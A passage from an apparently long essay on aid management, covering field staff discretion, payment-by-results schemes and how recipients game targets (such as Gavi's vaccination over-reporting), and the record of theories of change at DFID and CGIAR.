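An agency can give its staff permission to use their judgment without giving them any reason to do so. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which people have only if they can use that right in practice. DFID's "Smart Rules" were meant to let field staff make more decisions, but they also made a named official responsible for each programme. Honig's brief *Managing Better* (Center for Global Development, 2020) suggests that these officials became cautious to protect themselves, so much of the new freedom went unused. A department head at another donor told Honig that he had asked his staff to draft a directive telling field staff to use their judgment more. Honig thought the department head should first have found out why field staff weren't already doing so.

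Agencies also tend to tighten control over time, largely regardless of the evidence. When a field officer misuses her freedom, people can see the mistake and head office writes a rule against it, but nobody notices when a rule stops an officer from doing something useful. If the nurse project's officer never visits the villages, nobody will ask why she didn't find out what kept women at home.

The IGC post objects that how well field judgment works depends on who exercises it, which Honig's data can't settle. An officer who has the wrong aims, or who knows little about how to achieve the right ones, may do worse with more freedom. The post recommends hiring better people first, and cites an experiment in Zambia where job advertisements that emphasised career prospects attracted more qualified health workers. These workers cared no less about their communities and delivered services more effectively.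 The post adds that incentives sometimes work even where results are hard to measure, as when paying teachers to turn up improved what children learned.

Honig responds to the problem of bad judgment by arguing that managing by targets is fallible too. He would keep measuring, but mainly to find out what a project had achieved, not to direct it from week to week. According to the IGC post, an agency probably can't keep these two uses separate, because staff who know which figure evaluators will use are likely to work towards it. The Nigerian study suggests one way to reduce this problem. Engineers from outside the organisations assessed whole projects, so an official would have found their assessments harder to influence than a count of her own activities.

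Agencies that answer to hostile politicians may be unable to loosen control much, even when the evidence favors it. Honig's interviewees in South Africa mentioned Congress thirteen times and Parliament once. In an interview with Maya Gainer for *SAIS Perspectives*, he suggested that donors could divide the work. Agencies that prefer tight control would take the verifiable projects in stable countries, and agencies that already trust their field staff would take the rest. Green (2018), in *Book Review*, wished that Honig had said more about what an agency under attack could do for itself, and wondered whether DFID would stay as well protected as Honig believed. Two years later the British government merged DFID into the foreign ministry.

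## Payment by results and the gaming of targets

A donor that can't judge a project from a distance, and doesn't trust its field staff to judge it either, can offer to pay only for the result. *Payment by Results in Aid* (Dijkstra, 2023) defines payment by results as an arrangement in which the donor pays at least part of the money after the recipient has achieved results they agreed in advance. The recipient may be a national government, a charity, a company, a clinic or a single health worker. Targets, which ordinary projects use to manage the work, now determine how much the recipient earns.

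*Cash on Delivery* (Birdsall, Savedoff and Mahgoub, 2010) proposed that a donor promise a low-income country a fixed sum for every additional child who completed primary school. The government could spend the money however it liked. A third party would verify the number before the donor paid, and the contract and results would be public, according to Devpolicy's *A new approach to aid* (2010). In an endorsement of the book, Easterly praised the plan for emphasising outcomes over inputs.

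Such a contract is attractive because it leaves out most of what makes a logframe rigid. If the nurse project's funder had promised $500 for each additional attended birth, the manager could have switched to auxiliary midwives when nurses began to emigrate, without asking anyone.

Donors had other reasons to like the idea. They had long given aid in return for promised reforms, which governments often failed to carry out, and paying afterwards seemed to solve that. It also gave ministers something to show taxpayers. *Payment by results in international development* (Clist, 2018) reports that by 2016 DFID had 19 programmes with some payment by results, worth £2.2 billion over several years. About 30% of that money depended on results.

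### What happens to unpaid work

The best-known objection comes from a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer can measure some of them much better than others. Tying pay strongly to a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones, because every hour a worker spends on them now costs her money. Clist and Verschoor (2014) apply this multitask model to aid in *The Conceptual Basis of Payment by Results* and point out that a good measure must do more than correlate with the outcome the donor wants.

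Imagine a clinic nurse who spends 20 hours a week vaccinating babies, at five an hour, and 20 hours treating sick children, at two an hour. A donor starts paying the clinic $20 per vaccination. If the nurse moves ten hours from treatment to vaccination, the clinic gives 50 more vaccinations and earns another $1,000 a week, but she treats 20 fewer sick children. The donor can count vaccinations perfectly, but might still do better to pay the clinic a fixed sum.

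The example assumes that she works the same 40 hours either way. If the money makes people work harder, paid and unpaid work can both improve. A health worker in a Zambian scheme said that colleagues who used to arrive late were now on time and had stopped taking shortcuts.

Studies have found both effects. In Rwanda, health workers told interviewers that they sometimes had to choose between the care a patient needed and the care that earned a bonus. In Tanzania, bonuses for maternal and child health improved staff attitudes and teamwork in those services, but not in others. In Zimbabwe, researchers found no decline in the unpaid services they examined. This is a weak test of whether payment diverts effort, because the paid services didn't improve much either, so staff may have shifted little effort toward them.

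People often call all these behaviours gaming, but they need different remedies. An audit can catch false reporting, in which staff claim vaccinations they never gave. It won't catch a clinic that neglects sick children but reports its vaccinations honestly. Nor will it stop "cherry-picking", in which the clinic does vaccinate more children but chooses those who live near the road. A donor can discourage cherry-picking by paying more for harder cases. Nepal's Employment Fund, for example, paid training providers more for placing disadvantaged trainees in jobs, and its evaluators saw no obvious cherry-picking.

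Clist found little evidence of cherry-picking or neglect in the eight DFID-funded schemes he reviewed, but he adds that few recipients would admit to either. Staff on the Girls' Education Challenge, a British programme in 18 countries, said that payment by results gave them reasons to favour the short term, but claimed they had not done so in their own projects.

### Gavi's $20 a child

The clearest evidence that payment can distort reports comes from vaccination. In 2000 Gavi, an alliance that funds immunisation in poorer countries, set up a scheme called Immunisation Services Support. Gavi invested in a country's immunisation services for a few years, then paid the government $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

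Governments supplied the numbers from their own administrative records. Gavi later explained that it chose this source because it needed timely figures and the board wanted to strengthen governments' data systems instead of creating parallel ones.

In *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008) compared official reports of vaccination coverage with household surveys, which did not affect Gavi's payments to countries. They estimated coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, then tested whether the gap between a country's reports and its surveys was larger when Gavi was paying that country. The test allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them.

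The gap did grow under the scheme. Fifty-one countries had received payments by 2006. Their official reports implied that 13.9 million additional children had been immunised, but the surveys suggested 7.4 million, with a plausible range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 a child, the surveyed increase would have earned about $150 million, but Gavi had paid $290 million.

Gavi replied that household surveys tend to give lower coverage than estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, perhaps because the surveys rely on mothers remembering their children's vaccinations. This is a reasonable doubt about the 7.4 million figure. But mothers also forgot vaccinations before the scheme began, so forgetting alone doesn't explain why the gap grew when the payments started.

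Administrative figures are often inaccurate without anyone lying, because nobody knows how many children live in an area or because clinics miscount doses (Cutts, Claquin and colleagues, 2016). Lim and colleagues also found large gaps in an earlier period, during an international campaign for universal childhood immunisation. Countries could evidently over-report without being paid $20 a child, but they did it more when the money was available. Gavi noted that the study had not found any misuse of its funds.

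WHO and UNICEF stood by their own coverage estimates. However, in *Measurement of immunisation coverage*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Burton, Neil and colleagues (2009) agreed on behalf of both organisations that surveys should periodically check the routine figures.

Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, re-examined the case using African data. They again compared administrative records with independent surveys, and concluded that governments had misreported vaccination to a foreign donor. Administrative records overestimated coverage by 5% across 41 African countries, according to a summary by the Center for Global Development, the think tank that had also published the cash-on-delivery proposal. Because Gavi paid only for the *increase* in coverage, even an error of 5%, small next to Lim and colleagues' figures, could greatly inflate the progress a country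 was paid for. If true coverage rises from 60% to 65% and a country reports 68%, it overstates its coverage by about 5% and its progress by 60%.

Sandefur and Glassman found a different problem in primary schools, where the government itself was misled. After several countries replaced school fees with a government grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from survey figures. Each name a head teacher adds to the register brings in more money. A ministry may therefore pass on false figures without knowing it, and a donor that checks only the ministry's arithmetic won't notice.

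It is harder to settle whether Gavi's money raised vaccination at all. Gavi's account, *GAVI helps DTP3 coverage rise after stagnation*, cites an independent assessment from 2006 that credited the scheme with increases, especially in countries that started with the lowest coverage. Gavi originally supported only countries with an annual income per person of up to $1,000. In *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates*, Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2015) compared countries on either side of that line and found no robust increase in coverage with this vaccine. Their comparison provides little evidence about much poorer countries, where the money may have mattered more.

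Gavi suspended the payments after the 2008 study and discontinued them from 2013. By 2014 it was moving to better verification. Fan and McQueston (2014) welcomed this in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* as important and increasingly feasible. The Center for Global Development had warned in 2008 that people would misread the study as an indictment of performance incentives in general. One scheme can't settle whether such incentives work in general, but this one does show how risky it is to let recipients report the number that determines their payment.

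### The price of a false report

Suppose a donor pays a district $20 for each additional child vaccinated. The district's clinics report 15,000, but a household survey finds only 6,000. The donor pays $300,000 instead of the $120,000 the district earned, or $50 for each additional child actually vaccinated.

The $180,000 overpayment may still do some good if the district spends it on health. The false number can do more harm than the lost money, because health officials who believe it will think another 9,000 children are protected and may not send anyone to vaccinate them.

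If an independent survey costs $40,000, the donor can pay $160,000 for the 6,000 children and the survey, or about $27 a child. Checking is clearly worthwhile in this district. But surveying every district every year would be expensive, and a survey small enough to be cheap may be too imprecise to set a payment.

Spot checks are cheaper, but they need heavy penalties to deter overclaiming. If the donor surveys one district in five and only takes back any overpayment it finds, a district that overclaims by $180,000 keeps $144,000 on average (0.8 × $180,000). To remove that gain, the donor would also have to fine each district it caught $720,000 (0.2 × $720,000 = $144,000), which is six times what the district honestly earned.

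Few donors would impose such a fine on a poor district. Many find it hard even to withhold money that a recipient hasn't earned. Dijkstra cites a survey of 46 education staff at five aid agencies. Of these, 60% said they tended to change the indicators when recipients missed them, because it was politically difficult not to pay. Just over half had experience of reducing or ending funding, but the money often went to another part of the same project.

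### Paying for the wrong thing

In two pilots, DFID paid the governments of Rwanda and Ethiopia for results in education. Both governments earned money for each additional student who sat certain exams, though students can sit an exam without having learned much. Rwanda could also earn money by improving its teachers' English, and Ethiopia by increasing the number of students who passed.

The added measures didn't work either. In Rwanda, the teachers tested, the English test and the test conditions all changed from year to year, so a higher score didn't show that anyone's English had improved. In Ethiopia, the examiners graded on a curve, which should keep the pass rate about the same however much students learn. The pass rate still rose, apparently because the exam agency changed how it calculated the rate. DFID paid for the increase, though nobody showed that the agency made the change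 to earn the money.

Independent evaluators found no consistent effect on school completion in Rwanda, and couldn't reasonably attribute Ethiopia's performance to the pilot there. Many Ethiopian officials and head teachers didn't know about the pilot. The payments were small for a national government and lasted only a few years, so the pilots were a poor test of what a large, long-lasting reward might do.

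Oxfam's *Payment by Results hasn't produced much in the way of results* quotes the British government's description of payment by results as making payments "contingent on the independent verification of results". But these pilots relied on standard data from the governments being paid. The quality of that data seems to have declined once money depended on it, although supporters had hoped that payment would give governments a reason to improve their statistics.

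Independent checks would not have been enough, as a scheme in Ghana shows. From 2008, four donors and the government rewarded districts for good administration, including publishing accounts and holding meetings. Independent consultants visited every district. The share of districts that met the minimum conditions rose from 36% in 2008 to 96% in 2013. Sabbi and Stroh's 2020 study, as summarised by Dijkstra, compared the scores of 216 districts with an index of the quality and quantity of their public services. The correlation was only 0.11, so a district's score was almost no guide to the state of its schools, water or clinics. To satisfy the indicator, officials in one district held and minuted meetings that nobody wanted, while officials in another wrote the minutes without holding the meeting.

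A health programme in rural Pakistan also looked successful until an evaluation used a different measure. DFID paid charities according to three indicators of how many services they provided. The programme's own data were encouraging, and so was an independent review halfway through. The later evaluation compared the programme areas with areas outside it and found, to DFID's surprise, that on most indicators the programme areas had improved no more than the others or had done worse. Clist had warned in an earlier paper, *Payment by Results in Development Aid*, that such illusory gains are likely when a donor uses the same indicator to reward performance and to measure it.

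### What the health trials found

The best evidence comes from health, because researchers can randomly assign some clinics to a payment scheme and compare them with the rest. Dijkstra summarises the 2021 Cochrane review by Diaconu and colleagues, which covered 59 studies in low- and middle-income countries. Compared with ordinary care, payment for performance may have slightly improved people's health and the quality of services. Effects on the use of services were mixed. For instance, more people had HIV tests, but fewer households used bed nets. The reviewers had low certainty in most of these findings. They were more confident that schemes paying directly for staff and medicines increased the supply of both.

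They also found little sign that schemes harmed the services they did not pay for, though again with low certainty. This is some reason to doubt that the multitask problem is as common as the theory suggests. But few studies looked for it, and another review, by Singh and colleagues, found seven studies that reported declines in unpaid activities and seven that reported gaming or false reports.

Clinics in these schemes usually received more money than clinics in the comparison group, so any improvement may come from the extra money and not from the conditions attached to it. Diaconu and colleagues found little or no difference in health outcomes in studies that compared payment for performance with another intervention.

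A study's design can also affect its findings. Ogundeji and colleagues reviewed 96 studies from richer and poorer countries and found that the less rigorous ones were 24 times more likely than randomised trials to report a positive effect. In a 2022 review of 81 studies from poorer countries, Duvendack found no such difference between stronger and weaker designs. But she too found more success with outputs than with outcomes, and thought the overall results were probably too favourable.

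Some schemes did harm. In a randomised trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Huillery and Seban found that clinics that were paid for each service cut their fees and tried harder to attract patients. But fewer patients came, possibly because people took the lower fees as a sign of worse care. The health of newborns deteriorated, and staff became less satisfied and less motivated. In Afghanistan, a bonus scheme produced no statistically significant increase in services. Verification took 23% of its budget. The scheme cost $1,241 for each year of healthy life it saved, compared with an estimated limit of $349 for good value there.

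The most encouraging results come from the Salud Mesoamérica Initiative, which worked in the poorest areas of Central America and southern Mexico. The initiative and each government shared the cost of a project equally. If outside surveys confirmed that the government had met its targets, it received a further 25% to spend on health as it chose. Five of the eight governments met their first set of targets.

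In El Salvador, Bernal and colleagues could compare the scheme with conventional aid that carried no reward for results, though the areas weren't assigned at random. Preventive care for mothers and children rose by 42% in areas with payment by results and by 20% in areas with conventional aid, relative to areas with only national funding. The gain came from the government hiring more staff and investing in more clinics, which it had the power to do, rather than from each health worker doing more.

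Results elsewhere in the initiative were more mixed. In a 2022 study of Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua, Hernández and colleagues found that more women gave birth in health facilities. Another study found that antibiotics for newborns with sepsis became more widely available, but that a smaller share of those newborns received the right ones. A donor that had paid for the availability of antibiotics would have counted the second result as a success.

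### How free is the method?

Cash on delivery was meant to let recipients choose how to achieve a result, and clinics in several World Bank schemes gained more control over their money. Clist found little extra freedom in other programmes. Charities in the Girls' Education Challenge paid closer attention to learning when about 10% of their money depended on it, but they took fewer risks because they could lose income if an experiment failed. They also still had to go through DFID's slow procedures to change their budgets and milestones.

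Donors also tended to pay for the steps towards a result. A school reform in Nepal had 84 indicators linked to payment, and learning outcomes accounted for 0.1% of the money. Donors were in effect paying for each row of a logframe. A government that replaced a step with a better one would have lost the payment for the original step.

Even a single indicator can be hard to change halfway through a contract if it rewards the wrong thing, because recipients need to know in advance what a donor will pay for, or they have no reason to work towards it. In Afghanistan, the scheme paid clinics to provide more services when part of the problem was that patients weren't coming. A scheme in Armenia avoided some of this problem by revising its indicators regularly, which also made them harder to game.

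Clist found no real example of the ambitious version of payment by results, in which a donor pays large rewards based on an excellent measure, repeatedly over many years, and the recipient is free to experiment. Its supporters can fairly say that it is untried. Clist thinks it naive to blame donors for this, since they have always struggled to make long commitments, withhold money and give up control. If we judge the ambitious version under normal working conditions, as Gasper's test requires, these difficulties count against it.

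The versions that did well in Clist's review attached a small payment to one bottleneck in a programme that already made sense. Nepal's Employment Fund, for example, paid training providers when their trainees were in work three and six months later. Employment outside farming rose by 15 to 16 percentage points compared with people who had no training. That is the effect of the whole programme, and the evaluation can't show how much came from the payments.

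### When to pay for results

Payment by results works best when the measure is close to the goal, someone independent checks it, and the recipient has enough influence over it. But a measure closer to the goal is usually further from the recipient's control. Clist and Dercon (2014), in *12 Principles for Payment By Results (PbR) In International Development*, warned that in the wrong setting payment by results performs worse than other contracts.

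The nurse district has about 80 maternal deaths a year. A bonus for reducing deaths would reward what the funder wants, but the count also varies by chance. If the risk stays the same and the deaths are independent of one another, the count will still be 70 or fewer in about one year in seven. A funder that paid for a fall of ten deaths would sometimes reward a district that had done nothing, and could refuse to pay one that had saved lives but had an unlucky year.

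The number of attended births is much steadier. With 8,000 expected out of 20,000, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 150, while the plan is to add 4,000. The district could therefore be confident of earning the money if it did the work. But an attended birth can still be unsafe, and the district could earn just as much by hurrying women through crowded clinics.

This choice is easier where one step leads quickly and reliably to the next. Dijkstra thinks payment by results suits water and energy better than health, and health better than education. An inspector can check whether a house has a water connection, and the company that installs it controls most of the work. A World Bank comparison looked at projects in water, energy and health. Of the 37 that paid for outputs, 85% met or exceeded their objectives, compared with about 57% of the 13 conventional ones. The figures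 come from the Bank's own completion reports, and the projects may have differed in other ways.

Even a simple count of electricity connections can hide poor quality. A Swedish-funded scheme in Zambia paid four companies for each home or business they supplied with off-grid electricity, and the companies had made 145,000 connections by September 2019. In a survey of 626 customers, 83% said their quality of life had very much improved. But 36% had had trouble with the product, and most of those problems were still unresolved.

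Payment by results can add the most when the recipient would not otherwise do what the donor wants. An electricity company may ignore poor households until someone pays it to connect them. But a recipient who doesn't share the donor's aim also has more reason to game the measure, so the donor needs stricter checks. When donor and recipient already want the same thing, Dijkstra sees little need to make the money depend on costly and risky measurements. If the district health office wants fewer women to die and lacks only the money, she would rather the donor gave it a flexible budget than paid it for each birth.

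## Did theories of change improve programmes?

Payment by results tries to improve aid by changing what recipients earn, whereas supporters of the theory of change wanted people to think harder about why a project should work. DFID formally adopted the method in 2010 and soon hired a consultant to find out how other organisations were using it. Her report, Vogel (2012), *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development*, says many people saw it as a way to revive the logframe's original purpose, which was to get planners to analyse causes. Staff had come to treat the logframe as a superficial exercise for the contract.

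Theories of change were designed to fix particular faults in the logframe. They give a long causal argument more room than the logframe's four rows and put the assumptions at the centre. Staff are also meant to keep revising them, which ought to stop them from becoming "lock-frames", plans that are fixed at the start and never updated.

Reviews of theories of change often treat three questions as one: whether staff found the method useful, whether they changed their plans because of it, and whether their programmes then got better results. Suppose the nurse project's staff spend two days on a theory of change and realise that a woman's mother-in-law usually decides where she gives birth. They may all call the workshop useful, but if the contract still requires 400 nurses, the plan will stay the same. If the manager does move $200,000 from training to family visits, the district will have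 40 fewer nurses. The visits may bring more women to the clinics, or they may annoy the mothers-in-law and bring no more women than before.

### What users said

Vogel interviewed 40 people in 25 organisations: nine donors, seven international charities, and nine research and training bodies. She found the organisations through an email survey and recommendations, and some put themselves forward. The interviewees broadly agreed on what a theory of change should cover, including the local context, the long-term change, the steps towards it and the assumptions behind them. They differed over its purpose, with some using it to map the steps from inputs to outcomes and others using it to question their own beliefs about how societies change. Vogel thought it worked best when people did both.

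Vogel's interviewees felt strongly that donors shouldn't make theories of change compulsory, because the method would then quickly become a compliance exercise and lose much of its value. Vogel wrote that people could use it "as poorly or as well as any other approach".

These interviews are good evidence of what experienced users valued and feared, but they provide little evidence of the method's effects. People who volunteer to discuss a method are probably keener on it than most, and Vogel didn't measure what happened to their programmes.

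*Understanding Theory of Change in International Development* (Stein and Valters, 2012) reviewed guidance on theories of change from donors, agencies and experts. It found confusion about what the term meant, and four overlapping purposes: planning a strategy, describing a programme, monitoring and evaluating it, and learning from it. Guidance shows what its writers hope people will do, which may differ from what they do. Still, the overlap causes a practical problem, because a diagram that has to win over a funder should look convincing, while a diagram for learning should show what the team doesn't know.

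Practitioners still seem to find theories of change useful, at least those who chose to use them and were willing to write or talk about them. For a book, Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell asked a group of practitioners how they used the approach and what its limits were. The contributors broadly thought it valuable for both planning and evaluation.

### Whether anyone changed a plan

Craig Valters, a co-author of the 2012 review, published research in 2014 on the Asia Foundation's use of theories of change in Timor-Leste, Nepal, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. He drew on it in *Theories of Change* (Valters, 2015), a paper for the Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a British think tank. He reported that writing the theories had encouraged "philosophical learning" across the projects of one country office. But he also wrote that theories of change often rested on weak and selective evidence, and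 could give "a misleading sense of security" about how critically anyone had examined a programme.

On this point a theory of change could be worse than a logframe, because a page of boxes and arrows looks like the product of serious analysis even when nobody has done any. Few people would mistake a four-row table for research. Valters also complains that organisations tend to draw change as though their own programme were at the centre of it. In the nurse district, fees, roads and family opinion were affecting attendance long before the project began.

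He wanted people to treat the method as a habit of questioning, because a formal document tends to go unused after the project starts. Among other things, he suggested that field staff keep diaries of local changes and problems, and that donors hold programmes to account for what they had learned and how they had adapted. A manager who could show that she had switched to village midwives because half of her new nurses had emigrated would then get credit for adapting.

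The Asia Foundation had tried something similar under a partnership with the Australian government that began in 2012. Its staff treated each theory as their collective "best guess". In regular "strategy-testing" sessions, they reviewed recent events, decisions, successes and obstacles, then reconsidered the theory. This is the most promising routine in Valters's paper, because it gives staff a fixed occasion to change their minds. But he describes only how it was meant to work, not how many plans changed or whether the changes helped. The Asia Foundation was one of the paper's two funders.

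Programmes can make this kind of revision without a theory of change. Valters cites a DFID programme in Nigeria, on citizens' ability to hold their state governments to account, whose *logframe* went through at least a dozen working versions. A logframe doesn't become a lock-frame if the donor allows it to change that often. Where the donor doesn't, adding a theory of change may not help, since many programmes run the two documents side by side and pay little attention to how they fit together. ODI's own post about the paper when it came out, *Hang on, do we know what a Theory of Change approach actually is?*, described the reinvention of tools as "potentially helpful but not tackling the root of the problem".

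Duncan Green of Oxfam was an early enthusiast for theories of change, but he was having second thoughts by the time he wrote *The Hidden Life of Theories of Change* (Green 2020). He had watched a tool for imagination and experiment turn into a tick-box "logframe on steroids". He was introducing a study of how theories of change had evolved, "not always in a good way", in a five-year programme funded by the Dutch foreign ministry and run by three charities.

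### CGIAR applies the method to research

The largest body of evidence comes from CGIAR, a global network of 15 centres that do agricultural research for poorer countries. Its climate programme, CCAFS, was an early adopter of theories of change. Theories of change are harder to apply to research than to a nurse-training project, because the outcomes of research are less predictable. CCAFS's *A theory of change approach to help tackle the world's greatest challenges* points out that engineers know what the outcome of their work will be, while research is "inherently a risky business".

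CGIAR reorganised itself in the late 2000s, bringing its centres' work together in large research programmes. A workshop report, CGIAR (2017), explains that the programmes' designers had to use theories of change to plan how research outputs would lead, through intermediate outcomes, to the network's overall goals. For a drought-tolerant maize, the chain might start with breeders releasing the variety, which is the only step they control. A government then approves it, seed companies multiply the seed, farmers plant it, harvests improve, and fewer families are poor.

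In 2020 independent reviewers assessed all 12 programmes, including whether their theories of change were useful. *Leveraging Theories of Change for Progress in Agriculture Research for Development* (2023), a post by CGIAR staff, lists five uses the reviews identified: setting priorities, assessing what scientific outputs contributed, winning and justifying funding, mapping the route to impact, and reporting. Setting priorities could change which research gets done, but a programme can use a theory of change to raise money and write reports without changing its research.

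*Synthesis of Learning from a Decade of CGIAR Research Programs* (Holderness, Howard and colleagues, 2021) looked at management more directly, drawing on 47 evaluations and reviews of the programmes, which had run in two phases from 2011. Most programmes became much better at drawing up theories of change in the second phase, but they rarely used them to manage the work after the initial planning.

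The evaluations gave several reasons. Some theories were poor, and research managers weren't used to managing with them. Funders and partners wanted something easier to read. The managers were also short of time because different donors wanted different reports. One donor's milestone system wasted time and undermined the theory-of-change reporting that the programme preferred.

Funding was probably as important as any of these. CGIAR's reformers had expected donors to pay into central funds that each programme could spend according to its own plan. Those funds fell from 35% of the total in 2014 to just over 20%, so programme managers were directly responsible for only about a fifth of their budgets. The rest came mostly as grants for particular projects. Many of the projects that managers had to fit into the programme came from donors with their own aims, and some drew it away from its theory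 of change.

Holderness and colleagues didn't check the quality of the evaluations they used, so they couldn't say how biased the evaluations were. But most of the evaluations focused on scientific inputs, activities and outputs, where CGIAR was strong, so the reviewers probably didn't set out to find fault with the management of outcomes.

### Why the theories couldn't show success

The 2020 reviews also concluded that the programme-level theories of change weren't suitable for judging progress towards CGIAR's overall goals, and so for holding programmes to account for more than their outputs. This is a serious limitation, because CGIAR had adopted the method to connect research with those goals.

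Part of the trouble was vague targets. The reviewers of the maize programme couldn't say precisely how far it had achieved its outcomes, because few of its milestones were specific or measurable. By its own estimate, the forestry programme would fully meet 23 of its 31 qualitative targets. The fish programme measured its success along the pathways in its theory and found that it fell short of its projections. The result was disappointing, but the programme was using its theory properly, because people could compare its predictions with what happened.

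More exact targets would not have solved the problem of adding up results. Evaluators of the forestry programme warned in 2014 that nobody could realistically add up its contributions to the wider outcomes, and that staff forced to try were "likely to creatively produce and report figures". Totals can be wrong even if staff report honestly. If a breeding programme and a policy programme both help the same 100,000 farmers start growing a new maize, each can fairly report 100,000, but the combined total counts every farmer twice.

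Time was an even bigger obstacle. Holderness and colleagues cite an estimate that a successful pilot takes 15 years or more to reach a lasting scale and produce social and economic benefits, while a programme phase lasted about a third as long. The outcomes that evaluators could see during a phase therefore came largely from older work. The fish programme's improved tilapia, for example, came from breeding that began in 1987, so if farmers were growing more fish by 2020, that couldn't show whether a theory of change from 2017 was right. The new systems programmes, which tried to improve whole farming landscapes, looked worse partly because they had no older research to draw on.

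Donors made this harder because they needed to show their own governments results on the ground, which could push programmes to write theories of change with development outcomes that research alone couldn't deliver. Most scientists' training hadn't prepared them for the later steps either. Reviewers in 2020 expected the programmes to fall far short of their 2022 targets. Covid-19 and the loss of the programmes' last year were partly to blame, but Holderness and colleagues thought the way CGIAR had set and measured the targets was a much larger problem.

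### A standard form for 32 Initiatives

CGIAR responded by standardising its theories of change. It replaced the programmes with 32 large research projects called Initiatives, and gave them common terms, tools and guidance. Staff put the theories on a digital platform, based budgets and planned results on them, and reported each year's results against them.

Belcher, Bonaiuti and Thiele (2024), in *Applying Theory of Change in research program planning*, assessed the process and the theories in the 32 proposals. They considered the common terms and tools and the link to annual reporting important advances, since reviewers of the earlier programmes had faced theories that varied widely. But they found that many of the 32 theories weren't clear or specific enough. Bonaiuti managed monitoring work at one of CGIAR's centres and had co-written the 2023 post praising the method, so this criticism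 is more persuasive than it would be from an opponent.

They gave three explanations. The teams had written their proposals in a hurry, in many places, under pandemic restrictions. Many people didn't fully understand the method. And scientists had different ideas about how research leads to development. A plant breeder, for instance, may think of research as producing a seed for others to adopt, while a social scientist may expect farmers and officials to shape the research from the start. If both approve the same diagram, it is likely to be vague where they disagree.

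Vogel's interviewees would have offered another explanation, that CGIAR had made the method compulsory. Belcher and colleagues recommend better templates, a monitoring specialist on each design team, training, and more accountability for how teams write their theories and use them over the life of a programme. This is close to the opposite of what those interviewees wanted. The 32 Initiatives can't settle the disagreement, because they all had the same requirement and the same rush. It would have helped to know whether teams with more time, or with a specialist, wrote clearer theories.

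### "Theory-rich but evidence-thin"

In 2025 CGIAR replaced the Initiatives with 13 programmes, and its evaluation service assessed how ready the new programmes were for evaluation. For *Evaluability Assessment of CGIAR's Portfolio 2025-2030*, Jersild, Lenne and colleagues (2026) read the planning documents, interviewed the teams and reviewed each programme under the same seven headings, from the causal argument to the finances. They didn't try to measure results.

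The theories of change were scientifically credible and internally coherent. But the programmes tended to be "theory-rich but evidence-thin". Many described a plausible route to impact without saying who would collect the data to check it, who would verify the data, or who would pay. In the maize example, a team might write that seed companies will take up the variety without saying who will telephone the companies in three years to find out. Where a theory was broad, the monitoring plan usually reverted to counting outputs.

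Few programmes had arranged to follow their partners after the funding ended, although nearly all had ambitions for 2030 and later. The exception was the programme that runs CGIAR's genebanks, which store seeds and other plant material, and which has its own long-term funding. Staff often held reflection sessions, but what they learned seldom reached decision-makers. The landscapes and policy programmes held these sessions frequently but did not document them. The nutrition and food systems teams did better by building reflection into their regular reviews and using evaluation findings to correct course.

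The programmes had only just begun, so the assessors couldn't have seen much management of any kind. But CGIAR's evaluators had already said of the 2020 reviews that the design of theories of change had progressed well and that staff urgently needed to use them better during the work. Two reorganisations later, the designs had improved again and their use was still in doubt. CGIAR's record suggests that people can get much better at writing theories of change without managing research differently.

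In response to the assessment, CGIAR's management planned to provide guidance on targets and indicators by the third quarter of 2026, a set of common pathways for teams to use by the end of that year, and training and support for staff by the end of 2027. Common pathways make sense where the steps are alike, as when several breeding teams depend on the same kind of seed company. They also make it easier to copy a plausible chain without checking whether it holds in a particular country. The plan would not give programme managers control over more of their money.

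### The dispute over the method's value

Theories of change have many more users than in 2012, and more doubters. Debates hosted by the FCDO and the UK Evaluation Society led Vogel, Wood and Aston (2026) to defend the method in *Countering Misunderstanding and Misuses of Theories of Change*. They write that theories of change may have fallen short because people misunderstand what they are, misuse them, and suffer from "a poverty of imagination" about what they could be.

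Critics make two main arguments. Green argues that the theory of change has turned into the thing it was meant to replace. 3ie, an organisation that funds and reviews impact evaluations, argues that most theories of change aren't theories, in a post calling for the theory to come back into the theory of change. A scientific theory rests on evidence gathered over time, and people can use it to make predictions, test them, and improve the theory. What organisations call a theory of change is often a logframe or results framework with some assumptions added. 3ie disagrees with Vogel's 2012 statement that the central idea is "making assumptions explicit", because a list of assumptions doesn't explain anything.

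In the nurse project, "families want a nurse at the birth" is an assumption, and writing it down is better than leaving it unsaid. A theory would explain why some families want one and others don't. Perhaps families trust a nurse after she has safely delivered a neighbour's baby. In that case attendance should rise slowly at first and then faster, and most in villages where a nurse has already attended several births. If it rises equally everywhere in the first month, the theory is wrong, and the planners should look for another reason, such as the end of clinic fees.

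Vogel and colleagues could fairly answer that a team can benefit from discussing its assumptions long before it has a theory in 3ie's sense. For a new programme in an unfamiliar place, there may be no well-tested theory to use. In that case, the team should expect to be wrong about several things, and it will only find out which if it has written down what it expects to see. 3ie's demand for predictions is a more useful criticism than Green's complaint about donors, because a team can act on it immediately, while most teams can't change how donors behave.

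Gasper's objection to blaming the logframe's users also applies to defending theories of change on the grounds that people misuse them. CGIAR had scientists, money, written guidance and more than a decade of practice, and its evaluators were still asking for theories that people would use. Most charities have less of all four. If we judge the method by how it performs under normal working conditions, as Gasper would, we should count widespread misunderstanding as part of that performance.

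Vogel and colleagues answer the argument that good practice takes too many resources by describing how to apply their principles in three situations, one of them with tight resources. They conclude that users have to balance rigour against what they need the theory for. This is a better reply than telling everyone to try harder, but it would be stronger with evidence that a hurried team gets something from the pared-down version that it wouldn't have got from an hour's conversation.

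### What it would take to know

None of these reviews compares the results of programmes that used a theory of change with those of similar programmes that didn't. According to *Theories of change for transformation*, a chapter on what CCAFS learned, robust evaluation of the approach was "still some way off". Most of the major benefits that Campbell, Thornton and colleagues summarise concern learning inside project teams, which answers the first question and perhaps part of the second. In 2024 Belcher and colleagues still found little documented experience of using the method in research.

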